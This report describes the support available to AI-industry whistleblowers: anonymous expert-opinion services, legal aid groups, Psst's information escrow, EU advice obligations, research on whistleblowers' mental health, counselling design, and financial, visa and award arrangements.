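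A charity's caseworker can often give better practical advice than a lawyer on matters such as which phone to use, how to keep a dated diary and what to arrange before losing a salary, but that advice is not privileged in its own right. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, warns that its own guidance conversations are not privileged and that a court could later obtain them. It asks people not to share any details of their concern in these conversations.

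British law gives workers another reason to start with a lawyer. Telling a lawyer about wrongdoing to get legal advice is a protected disclosure, and it does not have to meet the extra conditions that apply to telling a regulator.

AIWI's route starts with an anonymous technical question and moves on to lawyers only if the insider is still worried. Where the law permits, AIWI then introduces the experts to the lawyers. This works well for someone who is merely puzzled, but an insider who already holds company documents or whose manager suspects her should see a lawyer first and let the lawyer find the expert.

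### Third Opinion, step by step

Nathan Labenz needed a competent outsider to tell him whether his worry about GPT-4 was reasonable. AIWI, then called OAISIS, opened a service for people in his position in December 2024. In OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), the nonprofit offered them anonymous opinions from independent experts. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process:

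1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that could identify her or her employer.
2. She submits it through a form that opens only over Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from.
3. She receives login details and checks back every day or two for a reply.
4. AIWI arranges an anonymous call to refine the question and discuss which experts to ask. She can suggest people, and she can refuse to let anyone see the question unless she knows who they are.
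5. AIWI approaches the experts, who must have no meaningful tie to her employer. They see the question only after they agree to keep it confidential.
6. AIWI passes on their answers and relays any further questions, which can take several weeks.
7. She decides what to do next. AIWI can put her in touch with lawyers, and it deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

AIWI illustrates this with Tom, an invented employee whose lab does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. During the call, he and AIWI replace this with broader questions, such as what should determine whether a lab publishes its evaluations, when it should keep them private, and what leading labs have done in public. Tom suggests two researchers to answer them, and AIWI suggests a third. After about three weeks he has their answers and uses them to argue for a change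 inside the lab, without having had to tell anyone outside that it does not publish its evaluations.

However, the engineer will get only a general answer if she keeps her question general. She could ask when a developer might reasonably skip a biosecurity test, but not whether her company's score of 61% on a particular virology test was alarming. AIWI tells people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question would recognise its source. This becomes more likely as the question fits her problem more closely. AIWI also suggests rewriting the question with a language model on her own computer to disguise her style, but that won't disguise her voice on the call. If this worries her, she can ask to discuss the question in writing.

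AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. Its description of the service omits how many questions it has answered, so outsiders can't judge how often it helps. AIWI also tells its experts never to advise anyone to break a contract. That is sensible for researchers without legal training, but some confidentiality clauses cannot lawfully stop a person from reporting to an authority, and only a lawyer can tell a whistleblower whether theirs is one of them.

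### Law groups that take AI cases

The Contact Hub lists seven organisations. The table summarises AIWI's descriptions of them, except for the figure for Psst, which comes from *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

| Organisation | Where it works | Main subjects | Fees | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psst | US, UK | Technology, government | None | About 100 requests in its first year |
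| The Signals Network | US, international | Technology, government | None | About 40 cases in a year, a third of them in technology |
| Whistleblower Aid | US; abroad with other lawyers | Technology, government, national security | None, except a small share of any SEC award | About half its cases in technology |
| WHISPeR | US | National security, human rights | None | Represented Edward Snowden |
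| Government Accountability Project | US | Government misconduct, national security | Greatly reduced or none | More than 8,000 whistleblowers in over 40 years |
| Protect | UK | Government, corporate misconduct | None | About 3,000 cases a year |
| Whistleblower-Netzwerk | Germany | Corporate misconduct | None | Germany's largest such group |

AIWI chose these groups itself and is a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, so the list isn't an independent ranking. Most of the groups have no AI experts on staff, and AIWI offers to provide specialists.

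Psst and Whistleblower Aid both take technology cases, but they may treat the engineer's differently. Psst accepts concerns about conduct that may be legal but still poses a risk to the public, according to AIWI's *Psst*. Whistleblower Aid will take a case without clear law-breaking if the public interest is significant, but cases with no suspected law-breaking are outside its scope, according to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*. If she can't name a rule that the company may have broken, Psst is probably the better first choice.

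Psst has lawyers admitted to practise in California, New York and Washington, DC. Whistleblower Aid's lawyers are admitted in Washington, Maryland, New York and Connecticut, so an engineer in San Francisco should ask who would advise her on Californian law. She should also ask what "no fees" covers. Psst's first consultation is free, but a lawsuit can last for years, and she may need a different lawyer or a grant to finish it.

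Whistleblower Aid helped Frances Haugen release Facebook's internal documents in 2021. In WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), she discussed a new initiative to help future whistleblowers.

### Information escrow and Psst's Safe

Many insiders hold only one piece of evidence and don't want to be the first to speak. Information escrow lets them leave a report with a third party, who releases it only when a set condition is met, usually when a second report about the same thing arrives.

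Psst, an American nonprofit, opened an online escrow called the Safe in January 2025, as TIME reported. According to Psst, a depositor describes her concern and can then keep the deposit encrypted until another one matches it, send it to Psst's lawyers at once, or store it privately with a date stamp in case she wants it later.

Suppose the engineer deposits a note in March saying that her company released a model without the required biosecurity test. She asks Psst to contact her only if there is a match. In May, someone in the communications department also makes a deposit. He helped write a public report stating that the model passed every required test, but nobody could show him any biosecurity results when he asked for them. Both listed the same company and area of work in their deposits.

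Psst's lawyers see the match, decrypt the two deposits and contact each person separately. Psst doesn't reveal either depositor's identity to the other unless both agree to work together. The engineer knew that a test was missing, and her colleague knew what the company had told the public. Together they have evidence that the company made a false statement about safety, which an authority can check against the company's records. The company will also find it harder to trace the report to one person, since no single employee knew everything in it.

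The matching is fairly crude. The Safe's first version leaves company name and area of work unencrypted so that the lawyers can compare them. If the engineer had chosen "testing" and her colleague "public relations", the lawyers might never have matched them, but they might have matched two people with unrelated complaints about testing. GIJN reports that Psst loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto. Callisto matches reports of sexual assault by a unique identifier for the perpetrator, but a safety problem has no such identifier.

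A team at Harvard has built a prototype that would remove the need to trust Psst's staff with early access. Trapp explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that the insider's device encrypts the report and splits it into fragments, which go to servers run by different organisations. For example, the designers might use five servers and require any three fragments to rebuild a report. The servers release the fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived, and only the intended recipient can then decrypt the report.

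An employer could also abuse the Safe. A manager could deposit an invented concern about biosecurity testing, ask to hear about any match, and learn that somebody on the team had talked. The Harvard team has built ways to check that a depositor works for the company. In one, the depositor e-mails a randomly generated grocery list from a work account to a private one, and the mail server's signature proves where it came from. This would exclude outsiders but not the manager, so Psst's lawyers need to question both depositors before telling either one about a match.

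The greater risk for most depositors is that their deposit is never matched. The Safe received 55 deposits in its first year, and Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that it had found at least one match. Most users wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, which left fewer deposits to match.

The chance that someone makes a deposit depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each colleague who knows about the missing test has a 2% chance of making a deposit, independently of the others. If 39 colleagues know, the chance of at least one deposit is 1 − 0.98³⁹, or about 55%. If only three know, it is about 6%. Escrow is therefore least likely to help with the most closely held secrets, which may include the most dangerous ones.

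While she waits, no authority has received a report, so she probably has none of the protection that depends on having made one. The company may also release the model or lose the records in the meantime. On the day she makes the deposit, she should decide how long to wait for a match before talking to a lawyer anyway. According to Psst, waiting for a match and asking for a lawyer both count as seeking legal advice, which helps make the deposit privileged. The private record is for her own use, so she shouldn't assume it is privileged too.

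### Established advice services

Protect, a British charity, has given whistleblowers free advice since 1993, when it was called Public Concern at Work. Its lawyers and advisers help people decide how to raise a concern and whether the law would protect them. If AIWI's figure is right, Protect handles 3,000 cases a year, compared with about 200 for the Government Accountability Project, which has helped 8,000 whistleblowers over 40 years. Protect's experience with thousands of disputes in which an employer ignored a warning would help an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, even if her adviser knew nothing about biosecurity evaluations. AIWI notes that Protect isn't a law firm, so she should ask at the start whether privilege covers the call.

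The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority (Huis voor Klokkenluiders), a public body that opened in July 2016, gives free, confidential advice to several hundred people a year. It can also investigate wrongdoing and retaliation. The law puts advice and investigation in separate departments because an adviser is on the whistleblower's side, while an investigator must be neutral.

By the end of 2017 the authority hadn't completed a single investigation, and most of its first board left after internal conflict and a critical outside review. Some whistleblowers had expected an ally who would clear their names, but the investigators also had to hear the employer's side. A new board took over in 2018, and the authority has since published investigations. Its early failure reflects the difficulty of investigating more than the quality of its advice. But callers see a single institution, so a scandal in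 one department can put them off using the other.

Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, runs advice centres in many countries. Since 2011 its Irish branch has run the Speak Up Helpline, which takes first calls and explains people's options. Those who need a lawyer go on to the Transparency Legal Advice Centre, a law centre that the branch opened in 2016, where solicitors give free advice under legal privilege. The two services have helped well over a thousand people. This arrangement would suit AI insiders because they wouldn't need to know before they call whether they have a legal problem, and the solicitors could spend their time on those who do.

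### What Article 20 requires

The Whistleblower Directive deals with support in its Article 20, which obliges member states to make three things available "as appropriate":

- comprehensive and independent information and advice on procedures, remedies, protection from retaliation and the rights of the accused. It must be free and easily accessible to the public, so people who haven't yet reported can use it.
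- effective help from the competent authorities in dealing with any other authority involved in protecting the whistleblower. Where national law provides for it, this includes a certificate that she qualifies for protection.
- legal aid in criminal cases and in cross-border civil cases, under the EU's existing rules.

National law determines whether legal aid covers other cases, including the kind a whistleblower is most likely to need it for, an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal in her own country. Existing legal aid rules also often include an income test, which a well-paid engineer may fail.

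Article 20 also allows, but doesn't require, states to provide financial assistance and support measures such as counselling for people involved in legal proceedings. States may give the whole task of providing support to an information centre or a single independent authority, or divide it among several bodies.

In France, anyone can ask the Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, for an opinion on whether they count as a whistleblower. This could be valuable to AI insiders, whose legal position is often unclear. The authority has six months to answer, which is too slow for someone deciding whether to report next week, but the opinion could still help them in court.

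Member states, rather than the EU AI Office, must provide advice. An insider in Berlin who wants to write to the AI Office can get advice from a German service, but the Directive doesn't require the service's staff to understand frontier models. Britain and the United States have no general duty like the one in Article 20, so people there depend mainly on charities and on lawyers who work for free or for a share of any money won.

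### Who should give the advice

Someone setting up a service has to decide where to put it. The table compares the three main choices.

| | The regulator itself | A separate public body | A charity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Weak: it may want the report, or may be at fault itself | Good if law protects its leaders and budget | Good towards the state; depends on donors and clients |
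| Funding | Secure | Fairly secure, but a government can cut it | Often short-term |
| Expertise | Strong on its own rules and, at best, on AI | Strong on whistleblowing law, weaker on AI | Varies; strong on practical problems |
| Trust | Low among people who distrust government | Depends on its record | Often highest at first contact |

Beri and Baker suggest including an advice body in an AI whistleblower office, partly because distress affects people's judgement and partly because violations of AI rules may not be obvious. Under their proposal, this body could determine whether a person has reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. A favourable answer would reassure the person and might help in court.

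A regulator can't judge a whistleblower's case without hearing the facts, and by then she has more or less made her report. If it hears of something dangerous, it may feel obliged to act whether or not she is ready. A mistaken "no" could also silence someone with a true warning. The regulator also can't properly advise her to choose a rival authority or to complain about the regulator itself. It should limit itself to questions that only it can answer, such as whether missing tests fall within its remit, and answer them without asking for a name.

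A separate public body avoids most of these conflicts if it only advises. It can also issue certificates, which would carry more weight than a charity's. But a new body just for AI insiders would have too few cases to get much practice, as would a specialised reporting office. A country that already has a general advice body should add a technical specialist and a panel of outside experts to it.

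Charities can start sooner and take cases from several countries, and they seem the best first contact for people who distrust government, as every respondent in AIWI's survey did. But they are also easier to pressure, because a large company can threaten a small charity with a lawsuit. AI companies may try this, given that AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies. Charities' sources of income can also compromise them. Protect sells training to employers, and Psst raised its first funds from a Silicon Valley community charity and from individual donors it declined to name, according to Columbia Journalism Review. There is no evidence that donors influenced a case, but an insider can't rule out that one of them owns shares in her employer or its main competitor.

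For a country with no advice service, the best arrangement is probably a charity or law centre with its own lawyers and a multi-year government grant. The grant should come from a ministry that doesn't promote or buy AI, and it shouldn't depend on how many clients go on to report, since a good adviser will sometimes persuade a client that there is nothing to report. The organisation should publish the names of its large donors and refuse money from AI developers. Its lawyers should hire the technical experts themselves, because this gives the experts' advice the best chance of being legally privileged.

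## Psychological support for whistleblowers

An engineer who reports her employer may lie awake for months wondering whether it has identified her, even if she has a good lawyer. Researchers who question whistleblowers often find anxiety, depression and insomnia, but they know less about how common these problems are because nobody keeps a register of whistleblowers from which to draw a representative sample.

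### Studies of whistleblowers' health

*Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 people who had accused drug companies of defrauding the US government. Thirteen reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks, insomnia, migraine and shingles, and six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. The researchers had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how many of the 26 would have had such problems anyway. They also interviewed only people whose cases had succeeded, all of whom had received a share of the money the government recovered. The median share was $3 million. People who lost may well have fared worse. Of the 26 interviewed, 22 still felt that what they did was important.

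For *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018), in 2016 a Dutch team surveyed 27 people who had reported wrongdoing outside their organisation. The researchers compared them with members of a large national survey panel, including controls of the same sex, age group, education and family situation.

| Group | People | Severe general mental health problems |
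| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblowers | 27 | 44% |
| People with work disabilities | 194 | 34% |
| Cancer patients | 130 | 24% |
| Matched controls | 135 | 7% |
| Physically healthy people | 200 | 4% |

The gap between whistleblowers and their matched controls is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison with cancer patients is less certain, because the researchers could no longer rule out chance after adjusting for age, employment and other differences. They describe the two groups as similar. But a study of 27 whistleblowers could easily miss a real difference, and its best estimate was still that cancer patients had about half the whistleblowers' odds of a severe problem.

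In the same study, 54% of the whistleblowers had severe depression and 46% had severe anxiety, against 20% of the general population ("severe" means a score in the top fifth of the general population). About 85% had severe symptoms on at least one of five scales, which covered anxiety, depression, distrust, agoraphobia and poor sleep. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many ordinary people would probably also reach that level on at least one scale. If the five scales were unrelated, 67% would (1 − 0.8⁵). The real share is lower, because anxious people are often depressed and sleepless too, but it is probably well above 20%.

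*The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing* reports on a larger survey, conducted in South Korea. Two researchers searched newspaper archives for people who had reported wrongdoing to outsiders since 1990. They found 157, obtained contact details for 143 and received 127 completed questionnaires. Respondents scored higher on emotional problems, such as anger and a sense of being a victim, than on physical ones. The response rate was high, but the survey covers only people the press had named and has no comparison group of other Koreans.

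From 2016 to 2019, Kate Kenny and Marianna Fotaki studied how disclosure harmed whistleblowers' finances, personal lives and careers. The University of Galway's *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* describes whistleblowers who often had no financial support and little prospect of finding work in their field. In *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing*, Kenny and Fotaki criticise debates for focusing on getting employees to come forward and often overlooking the risk to them. Their work helps to explain why whistleblowers become distressed, but it doesn't establish how many do.

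Most of these samples probably overrepresent people with bad experiences. Van der Velden's team found its participants through a whistleblowers' group and a government advice service, and someone whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem has little reason to contact either. This bias is stronger in accounts by people who work with whistleblowers. *The mental health effects of whistleblowing*, a collection of one practitioner's observations, concludes that retaliation destroys lives and mental health "in most cases", but this can only mean most of the cases the practitioner saw. On the other hand, some people may have been too ill to answer a questionnaire. The studies are good evidence that serious distress is common among whistleblowers who seek help or become publicly known, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the engineer is to suffer it.

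### What causes the harm

None of these studies measured whistleblowers' health before they blew the whistle, so the studies can't prove that whistleblowing caused the illness. But they give some clues about which part of the experience is harmful.

In the American study, 22 of the 26 interviewees worked for the company they accused and four were outsiders. All 13 people with health problems were insiders. If health problems were unrelated to being an insider, this would happen only about one time in twenty. Cases took 4.9 years on average, but the outsiders went through the same kind of lawsuit, so long proceedings alone probably don't explain the harm. Retaliation is a more likely cause, since 18 of the 22 insiders said the company had put pressure on them. But most insiders also helped the investigators, in some cases by secretly recording colleagues, which would be stressful even if the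 employer didn't retaliate. One described meeting an FBI agent at a rest stop at seven in the morning to put on a recording device for a meeting at eight.

The Korean researchers tried to separate the causes statistically. Of their 127 respondents, 81 had lost their jobs. Once the researchers took household income into account, dismissal no longer predicted poor health, while low income predicted every kind of symptom. They suggest that protecting whistleblowers from a rapid loss of income could matter more than a right to sue for unfair dismissal. The analysis can't quite support this, because dismissal is one of the main reasons income falls, so holding income constant removes much of the harm of dismissal from the estimate. Illness can also reduce income, and all the factors together explained only 10% to 17% of the differences between respondents.

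The two surveys gave different results on whether people recover. In the Korean survey, people who had reported longer ago had fewer physical, behavioural and emotional symptoms. In the Dutch sample, people who had reported before 2012 were no better off than those who had reported later, though 27 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Retaliation and its financial consequences probably cause most of the psychological harm to whistleblowers, and years of uncertainty make it worse. If so, counselling treats the effects of problems that are still going on, and it can't replace a lost salary.

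### How distress affects the report

Distress can also make a whistleblower's report worse. These studies didn't measure that effect, but they found symptoms that could cause it. Dismissed whistleblowers in the Korean survey had significantly more trouble concentrating than those who kept their jobs, and both groups reported insomnia and fatigue.

An exhausted engineer may put off reporting to look for more evidence until the model is already public. She may confide in a colleague on the company's chat system and lose her anonymity. Her notes may lack dates or mix what she saw with what she suspects, which makes them less useful to an investigator and easier for the company's lawyers to attack. She may also dread checking the authority's inbox and stop logging in, and the authority may then close a true report because she hasn't answered its questions.

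Anger can have the opposite effect. The Korean researchers cite an earlier study in which people finally decided to speak out when their fear or indecision turned into anger. An angry person may send a message that reveals more than she intended. Unless the danger is immediate, an adviser can suggest that she write the report today and send it tomorrow.

Authorities can prevent some of this distress by keeping whistleblowers informed. Several of Kesselheim's interviewees complained that the government told them nothing. *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority (Huis voor Klokkenluiders), describes a similar problem with employers: those unsure what they may disclose sometimes tell the whistleblower as little as possible, so she doesn't know whether she can let the matter rest. Sending a short update on a promised date takes little effort, even when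 there is no news.

### Services and how to reach them

The Netherlands has paid for psychosocial support for whistleblowers since September 2022. Whistleblowers first contact the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, which can refer them to Slachtofferhulp Nederland, the national victim support organisation, for free help in coping with tension and uncertainty. People who assist a whistleblower, and others affected by the report, can also use the service.

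The interior minister described an evaluation of the service in a letter to parliament (Heerma, 2026, *Kamerbrief evaluatierapporten ondersteuning klokkenluiders*). Users liked the service, said it helped them keep going with their reports, and valued that it had no waiting list. Some had expected more intensive psychological treatment, which the service deliberately leaves out so that it can help people quickly. The evaluators recommended adding it. They also found that few whistleblowers, unions or workplace confidants knew the service existed.

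Few people use the service. In 2025 the authority received 697 new requests for advice and made 14 referrals for psychosocial support, about one for every 50 requests. That looks low, because about 90% of the people who asked for advice said they had suffered some form of retaliation. Some of those not referred will have needed no help or seen their own doctor. The service has funding until September 2027, and Heerma has promised to give parliament more detail on its long-term future in spring 2027.

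France's 2022 whistleblower law lets the authorities that receive external reports arrange psychological support for the people who make them. An authority may have this power without providing any support, so a whistleblower should ask whether it has a counsellor to refer her to. She can also approach the Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a nonprofit that French associations and unions founded in 2018, without reporting to an authority first. It offers psychological help and legal advice.

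AI insiders elsewhere depend mostly on charities. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, the Signals Network and Psst can pay for mental health care and work internationally, but LASST, which runs an American legal defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers, can't. The engineer can start with an anonymous consultation, and if she has a lawyer, the lawyer can approach the organisation for her. Each organisation decides case by case. AIWI advises contacting one at a time so that fewer people know about the case. LASST could still pay the legal bills while another fund pays for therapy. AIWI doesn't say how many people have received counselling this way, but the Signals Network's caseload is small, so few of them are likely to come from AI companies.

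Other whistleblowers can offer first-hand experience that professionals usually lack. Whistleblowers of America, a nonprofit, provides this kind of peer support, and the Korean researchers want governments to fund self-help networks where people can learn from each other how to cope. But peer groups carry risks for an AI insider. Conversations there generally aren't legally privileged, an upset member might repeat what she says, and in such a small industry another member might know her manager. A group that mixes industries is safer than one for AI staff alone. She can talk there about how her colleagues treat her without giving confidential details, such as which test is missing.

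### Whether counselling works

No study appears to have tested counselling or peer support for whistleblowers against a comparison group. Van der Velden and colleagues knew of no randomised trial in 2018. Users in the Dutch evaluation valued the service, but they might have recovered just as well without it, and the evaluation may have missed people who gave up early.

Such a trial would be hard to run. If counselling cut the share of whistleblowers with severe problems from 44% to 22%, researchers would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Dutch service, with 14 referrals a year, would take ten years to supply them, so several countries would have to pool their clients. Refusing help to half of these people would also be hard to justify. It would be fairer to give everyone basic support and offer the more intensive treatment to a randomly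 chosen half.

The lack of trials in whistleblowers is a weak reason to withhold help. There is good evidence that therapies for depression and insomnia work in other patients, and a whistleblower who can't sleep will probably benefit from the same treatment. It is less clear that a specialised service does better than a good ordinary therapist.

### Setting up a counselling service

A counsellor needs to understand retaliation but doesn't need expertise in AI. If a client says that her employer is reading her messages, an inexperienced counsellor may take this for paranoia, even though OpenAI's security team reportedly searched staff messages for the source of leaks. The counsellor should let the client decide whether to report, and leave legal questions to a lawyer. In a city like San Francisco, she should also check for conflicts of interest, such as already treating the client's manager.

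Psychological support for whistleblowers must be separate from the employer's assistance programme, the counselling that many companies buy for their staff. These programmes usually promise confidentiality and may be adequate for ordinary stress, but the company chooses and pays the provider, which may tell a manager who formally refers someone whether she attended. Some employers have also used counselling and psychiatric referrals to retaliate against whistleblowers. Fotaki presented research in 2016 on 25 whistleblowers, some of whom were forced into counselling by their companies, which tried to discredit them by portraying them as mentally ill. Van der Velden and colleagues cite earlier work in which between 10% and 42% of whistleblowers, depending on the study, had to see a psychiatrist as a reprisal. An engineer whose employer orders her to have a psychiatric assessment should call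 her lawyer before she goes.

Before the first session, a counsellor should explain what she might have to disclose. US federal courts have protected confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court extended the same protection to licensed social workers. But if a client sues her employer for emotional distress, a court may let the company see her therapy records, so she should discuss this with her lawyer before making that claim. English law has no equivalent privilege, and a court can order a therapist to hand over relevant notes.

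Therapists may break confidentiality if a client is about to kill herself, and many must report child abuse. In California, since *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), they must also take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens with violence. Describing a dangerous model would not normally trigger that duty, because it concerns violence by the patient. The engineer should still leave out the company's secrets, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence covers disclosures to officials and lawyers but not to therapists. A therapist needs no more detail than "my company lied about a test" to treat her. The counsellor should also keep technical details out of her notes.

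The fact that someone is in counselling can itself be sensitive, and a work calendar or an insurance claim may reveal it. The service should therefore pay counsellors directly and send its funder only annual totals. The authority investigating the report does not need to know about the counselling, and its staff might wrongly treat it as a sign that the reporter is unreliable. If one institution both refers people to counselling and investigates reports, as in the Netherlands, its advisers should keep the referral out of the investigation file.

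Finally, support should continue throughout the dispute, which might take five years. Eight weekly sessions would cover only the first two months. The service could follow them with one session a month for the remaining 58 months, making 66 in all. At an assumed €100 a session, that would cost €6,600 per client over five years. Clients should be able to move sessions to the weeks when they most need them, such as around a dismissal or a court hearing. The service should also give every client an emergency number at the start, because someone who becomes suicidal can't wait for the next appointment.

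## Financial help, legal costs and rewards

An engineer who loses her job over a report needs money immediately, but a lawsuit or an award may take years to pay. The table lists what she can lose, roughly in the order she would lose it, and what can replace each item.

| Loss | When it falls | What can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal fees | From the first paid consultation; heaviest during a lawsuit | Free lawyers, legal aid, defence grants; the company may have to pay them if she wins |
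| Salary | The day she leaves | An interim court order, emergency living support, later back pay |
| Unvested equity (shares she would have earned by staying) | Usually the day she leaves | An interim court order; back pay, if the court counts equity |
| Health cover, in the United States | Often the end of that month | Continued cover at her own expense, living support |
| The right to stay in the country | Often 60 days after the job ends | A new sponsor, an interim court order, immigration relief |
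| Vested equity | Often within months | Legal help, a settlement, money to exercise options |
| Future earnings | Over the following years | Compensation, career support, an award |

Legal fees in a retaliation case commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI, which also cites an average fall of 7% to 10% in whistleblowers' annual income. American employees can usually stay on their employer's health plan for 18 months after leaving a job, but they have to pay the whole premium, which for a family can exceed $2,000 a month.

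She can also lose equity she has already earned. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and many companies give departing employees only about three months to use it. She has to pay for the shares, and perhaps a tax bill, just after her salary has stopped. If the company is private, she may not be able to sell the shares afterwards.

### Keeping the job during the dispute

A court order that keeps the engineer employed until the trial prevents more of these losses than any grant could. Her salary continues, her shares keep vesting, her insurance stays in force and she keeps her visa sponsor. Ganz and Koch want courts to grant such orders whenever there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the whistleblowing law. They also want other laws to include a Californian rule that creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days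 of a protected report. The presumption helps most at the start of a case, before she can obtain the company's documents, but it doesn't apply if the employer waits more than 90 days to punish her.

Britain has a similar order, called interim relief. An employee who thinks her employer dismissed her for whistleblowing can apply to a tribunal within seven days of the dismissal, but a self-employed evaluator can't. If the tribunal thinks the employee is likely to win and the employer won't take her back, it can order the employer to keep paying her until the final hearing. She keeps that money even if she loses. The test is hard to meet, and someone who starts looking for a lawyer on the day of her dismissal may miss the deadline.

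### Back pay and equity

Back pay is what an employee would have earned between her dismissal and the judgment, usually minus what she earned elsewhere. At an AI company, the amount depends heavily on whether the court counts equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That makes the equity worth about $245,000 to $317,000 a year.

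If such an engineer is out of work for two years and loses $1.1 million in pay, a court that counted only her salary would award her between $480,000 and $620,000. Ganz and Koch think existing case law probably allows her to recover the equity too, but they want this written explicitly into statute because insiders deciding whether to report need more certainty.

They also recommend doubling back pay, as the Dodd-Frank Act does for people who report to the SEC. For this engineer, twice the lost salary would be between $960,000 and $1.25 million, roughly what she lost in salary and equity together. The amounts match only because her equity was worth about as much as her salary. If equity made up 80% of her pay, double her salary would cover only 40% of the loss.

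A statute should also set the date on which the court values a whistleblower's lost shares. If she loses shares worth $300,000 and their price triples before the judgment, the company would gain $600,000 by paying her the old value. The simplest remedy is to make the company give her the shares instead of cash.

California's SB 53, unlike other Californian whistleblower laws, doesn't expressly let people recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress, according to two lawyers from a firm that represents whistleblowers (*AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). An employee who can also sue under the state's general whistleblower statute has reason to do so, since that law allows damages. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would provide reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees.

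Ganz and Koch recommend California's approach to legal fees, under which an employee who wins can recover her lawyer's fees but doesn't have to pay the company's if she loses. Without that protection, people may be afraid to sue, because one unsuccessful claim against a company with a large legal team could bankrupt them.

### Visas

Most people on employer-sponsored work visas in the United States have up to 60 days after their job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. Sponsored workers in Britain usually get about 60 days too. A whistleblower on one of these visas who loses her job therefore has to look for a new one while her old employer may be telling the industry why she left. A support fund could pay for an immigration lawyer, but it can't extend the deadline.

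Beri and Baker suggest giving whistleblowers S visas, which let foreign witnesses stay in the United States. Under current law, a law enforcement agency must apply for the visa, the witness must have information about serious crime or terrorism, and the government can grant no more than 250 a year. The visa could suit someone who reports AI chip smuggling, one of the cases Beri and Baker have in mind. Skipping a safety test breaks civil law at most, so an engineer who reported it would not qualify.

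Another American rule may help a few insiders. People whose employer has an approved green card petition for them, and who are still waiting for a green card to become available, can apply for a one-year work permit in "compelling circumstances". The immigration service has given retaliation by an employer as an example. Someone who has just moved to San Francisco is unlikely to have reached that stage. The temporary permission to remain that Ganz and Koch propose would help her more than a larger claim for back pay, because she could stay to pursue the claim.

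### Defence grants for AI insiders

LASST, Psst and the Signals Network can pay for more than lawyers and therapy. The table summarises AIWI's description of what they cover.

| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | People who report on AI safety, and supporters such as relatives and journalists | Whistleblowers in technology and AI | Whistleblowers in technology, health care, business and government |
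| Where | American legal matters | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Other costs of a case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living costs during a case | No | Yes | Yes, but not long-term |
| Security, media training, career change | No | Yes | Yes |

Each organisation sets the size of its own grants, and AIWI's page gives no figures. All three can pay for future expenses as well as past ones, so the engineer should ask for a written commitment before she reports, or at least before she resigns. None of the three supports the disclosure of illegally obtained information, which is another reason to see a lawyer before copying any files.

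A support fund can help only a few people. Suppose the engineer needs $10,000 a month for rent, food and health insurance, and her lawyer charges $100,000 in the first year. That comes to $220,000, so a $2 million fund could support nine such people for one year. If the disputes lasted five years, living costs alone would be $600,000 per person, and the fund could support three people. This probably explains why the Signals Network doesn't cover long-term living costs.

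A fund can stretch its money by asking clients to repay grants if the company later pays their back pay or legal fees. It shouldn't take a share of an award, because it would then profit from encouraging people to report. It should also publish its criteria, the usual range of its grants and a deadline for decisions, because an insider who has only days to decide whether to report can't plan around an unknown sum that may arrive in three months.

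### Public relief payments in South Korea

South Korea's government pays whistleblowers relief as well as rewards. Under the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act of 2011, people can apply to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission for help with medical and psychological treatment, moving house, legal proceedings over retaliation, and lost wages. These payments are based on the whistleblower's losses, so they can qualify even if their report never leads to a fine.

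Rewards go to people whose reports bring in money for the state, and for years the maximum was 3 billion won (about $2 million). The commission could pay a smaller bonus for reports that served the public interest without bringing in money, and for years the maximum for that was 200 million won (about $140,000).

Separating relief from rewards would suit AI whistleblowing well, because the best report about a dangerous model may prevent its release and so lead to no fine. However, the South Korean act covers only breaches of laws on an official list, so an AI insider there would have to check the list before counting on any payment.

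### Awards for a share of the penalty

The SEC's programme is the usual model for awards. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. The percentage applies to the whole amount, so if the SEC collects $2 million, the whistleblower gets $200,000 to $600,000. She must have volunteered original information. The SEC pays less if she took part in the wrongdoing or waited unreasonably long to report it. If 30% is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30% unless something counts against her. She can apply anonymously through a lawyer.

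Lawyers often take these cases for a share of the client's award, usually around a third, so the client needs no money up front. The False Claims Act lets private people sue companies that have defrauded the US government and keep part of the proceeds. It could help an AI insider whose company sold a model to a federal agency and lied about having tested it. AIWI states that lawyers receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, but that seems to be the whistleblower's share under the act.

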